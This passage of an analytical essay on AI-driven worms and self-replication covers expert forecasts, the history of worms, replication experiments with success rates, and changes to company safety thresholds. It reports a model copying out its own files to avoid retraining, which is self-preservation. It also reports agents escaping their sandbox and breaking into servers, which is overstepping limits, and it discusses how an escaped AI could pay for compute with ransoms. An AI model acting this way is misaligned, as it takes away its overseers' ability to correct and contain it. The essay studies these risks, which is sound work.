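The chance of a very damaging worm rises 3- to 3.5-fold and the expected damage 3.3- to 4.5-fold, hence the summary figure of a three- to fivefold rise in risk. The increases are more credible than the dollar amounts. Since 2009, two worms have each done more than $1 billion in damage, or roughly $1 billion a year in total, so Halstead and Righetti call the respondents' baseline of $10 billion to $15 billion implausible. Their separate model, built from estimates of attackers' skills and willingness, gives an increase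 of about $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

Even the agreement about increases is weaker evidence than it looks, because the respondents had read an early version of the study, which argued that the exploit was the bottleneck. People who accepted this would expect more worms once AI removed the bottleneck. The respondents still disagreed about who would release the worms, especially about how willing governments would be. Most thought that restricting access to the models, or giving defenders a four-month head start, would reduce the risk, but they differed widely on how much.

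The respondents also estimated when AI would reach this level. The study's summary gives median dates of 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters, but its main text gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now call these forecasts conservative because the respondents made them before Mythos appeared. One Mythos exploit gave an attacker full remote control of a machine running the FreeBSD operating system, without any action by the victim. The exploit fell short of their definition of an elite exploit only because too few computers run FreeBSD.

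In mid-2026 they judged that the scenario had still not happened. Expert teams with large budgets had produced the exploits, and Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they could not rule out that a freely downloadable model of the same ability would be enough to bring it about.

The survey measured damage, which is a poor guide to what attackers gain, as WannaCry showed. If AI let many more people release worms like WannaCry, the world could become much more dangerous without criminals earning much more.

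### Worms as prior art

The history of worms can also make AI look less novel. In *AI Replication*, Rohlf (2024) described worms as "prior art" for self-replicating software and complained that writers on AI risk rarely examined how they worked or what constrained them. Early worms could reach more than a tenth of the computers on the internet within hours. Worms declined because the flaws they needed became more valuable for spying and crime, software became harder to exploit, defenders responded more effectively, and attackers came to prefer stealth.

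Rohlf argued that an AI trying to spread would face the same obstacles and a few more. It would need specialised processors and would have to attack distant systems whose inner workings it could not inspect. He thought an agent breaking out of its own closed environment was a more realistic worry, since it could examine that environment directly. He concluded that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because it needed real-time hacking abilities "that no existing model possesses".

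That forecast held for about 19 months. In May 2026 the Palisade researchers reported that a model had broken into one server after another and copied itself to each, although the researchers had made the servers easy to enter. His worry about closed environments was better founded, because OpenAI's agents got out of theirs two months later.

The historical part of his argument fits the table well. Mirai and WannaCry spread without anyone working on each victim, and Smominru earned millions from stolen computing power, without a language model. His reasons for the decline of worms also apply at least partly to AI-driven worms, because noisy attacks still alert defenders.

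His estimate of what crime would pay is much weaker. He put the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, and suggested that a steady income of that size could fund the training of new models. All known payments that year came to $892 million, enough for only about 180 payments of $5 million, and the median payment was $12,738.

### The case for a new threshold

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes its worm as "a fundamentally new threat" because the worm invents its attacks as it goes and does not depend on an AI company. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues more broadly that most dangerous abilities make existing risks worse, but that an AI that copies itself, spreads and adapts could escape human control permanently. Natural selection would then favour the copies best at avoiding detection and making money.

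Something like this selection happened in the older cases, but people did the selecting. After Mirai's code became public, rival operators copied one another's improvements and fought over the same devices. The Toronto worm sometimes edited its own code, so it did not need people for this. However, it averaged only about five generations of copies in a week, and the researchers did not test whether later generations spread any better.

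Selection also requires each copy to produce, on average, at least one more before somebody shuts it down. Air and colleagues ran a chain of copies across four countries that succeeded at every step, but copying succeeded less often in their repeated trials. With the largest Qwen model, excluding refusals, 19% of attempts produced a working copy at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts to replace itself. The model also refused the task in 327 of 421 attempts at the third step, though someone who had its files could probably train it not to refuse.

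*The AI Risk Spectrum* estimated in August 2025 that full replication would require a model to complete tasks that take people weeks. At the time, GPT-5 could complete tasks that take people about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeding half the time. Full replication would require more than copying a model to a weakly protected server, because the copy would also have to keep itself running and find money or computing power. None of the 2026 experiments tested those abilities for longer than a week.

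Some models have tried to copy themselves unasked in experiments. Air and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that Anthropic would retrain it to obey harmful requests. Given the chance, it copied its own files out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. In another study, researchers gave models control of a group of servers, and more than half of the models tried to replicate themselves under operational pressure. Researchers set up both situations, and none of the agents in the table is known to have copied itself anywhere on its own initiative.

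### How AI companies changed their thresholds

Some AI companies publish frameworks that tie safety measures to what their models can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first listed autonomous replication as an ability that would require ASL-3, its third level of safeguards. Air and colleagues report that version 2.0, in 2024, reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3. Version 3.0, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

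OpenAI made a similar change in 2025, when the second version of its Preparedness Framework moved autonomous replication from the tracked categories to a list of research topics. As a result, autonomous replication can no longer hold up a model's release. The tracked categories still include AI self-improvement, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The research topics include "Long-range Autonomy", which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". OpenAI's agents did roughly this when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although the company might not consider the break-in serious enough to meet the full definition.

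Both companies therefore gave the ability less weight while models were quickly improving at it in the AI Security Institute's tests. Other researchers continued to track it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) placed AI agents in a "yellow zone" for self-replication and proposed treating a safety score below 0.4 as an early warning. Several of Alibaba's Qwen models already scored below that. The updated 2026 edition still tests whether an agent is more likely to copy itself when it faces termination.

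### A low bar or a useful proxy

One argument against the old threshold is that replication is too low a bar. A reasonably good software engineer can rent computers and install software, while the most worrying scenarios involve expert hacking or better. An escaped AI would have far less computing power than the companies it was competing with, and would fall behind as their models improved. If it grew large enough to matter, it would be easier to find. Governments could also make it harder to buy computing power anonymously.

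Defenders accept much of this but find the threshold useful as a proxy. Replication is easier to define and test than most dangers, and a model that cannot replicate probably cannot do the worse things on its own. Defenders also worry that if the world tried to slow AI development, copies of an AI on rented machines in many countries would be harder to stop than companies, which have employees and offices that governments can find. The copies might keep improving while everyone else paused. Critics answer that governments able to enforce such a slowdown could probably limit the copies as well.

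The criminal record supports the critics on one point: replication alone is weak evidence of danger or profit, since programs far simpler than a language model have managed it. WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers but earned less in total than Conti made from an average victim. A threshold based only on self-replication would have placed WannaCry above Conti.

The remedies in the table are better evidence for the other side, because several depend on things a self-copying AI might not have. Anthropic could ban the extortionist's accounts only because he used its service. Patches stopped WannaCry because it relied on one set of flaws, and the Mirai case ended in guilty pleas because investigators could find its creators. A worm running a downloaded model on stolen processors has no account to ban and many ways into a network. If nobody launched it deliberately, there may be no one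 to arrest. Defenders could still target the relatively few machines powerful enough to run the model, much as investigators took over GameOver Zeus's network without seizing every infected computer.

An AI agent would need little money to keep running. Air and colleagues' smaller models run on a processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. Mining would be an impractical way to pay for it, since at Smominru's rate it would take 1,500 to 3,000 hijacked computers to rent one such processor. But a single ransom of $59,556, the median in 2025, would cover between three and seven years. An agent could spend the cryptocurrency directly on computing without converting it to cash. It would first have to persuade a victim to pay, and no victim is known to have paid in any of the AI cases so far.
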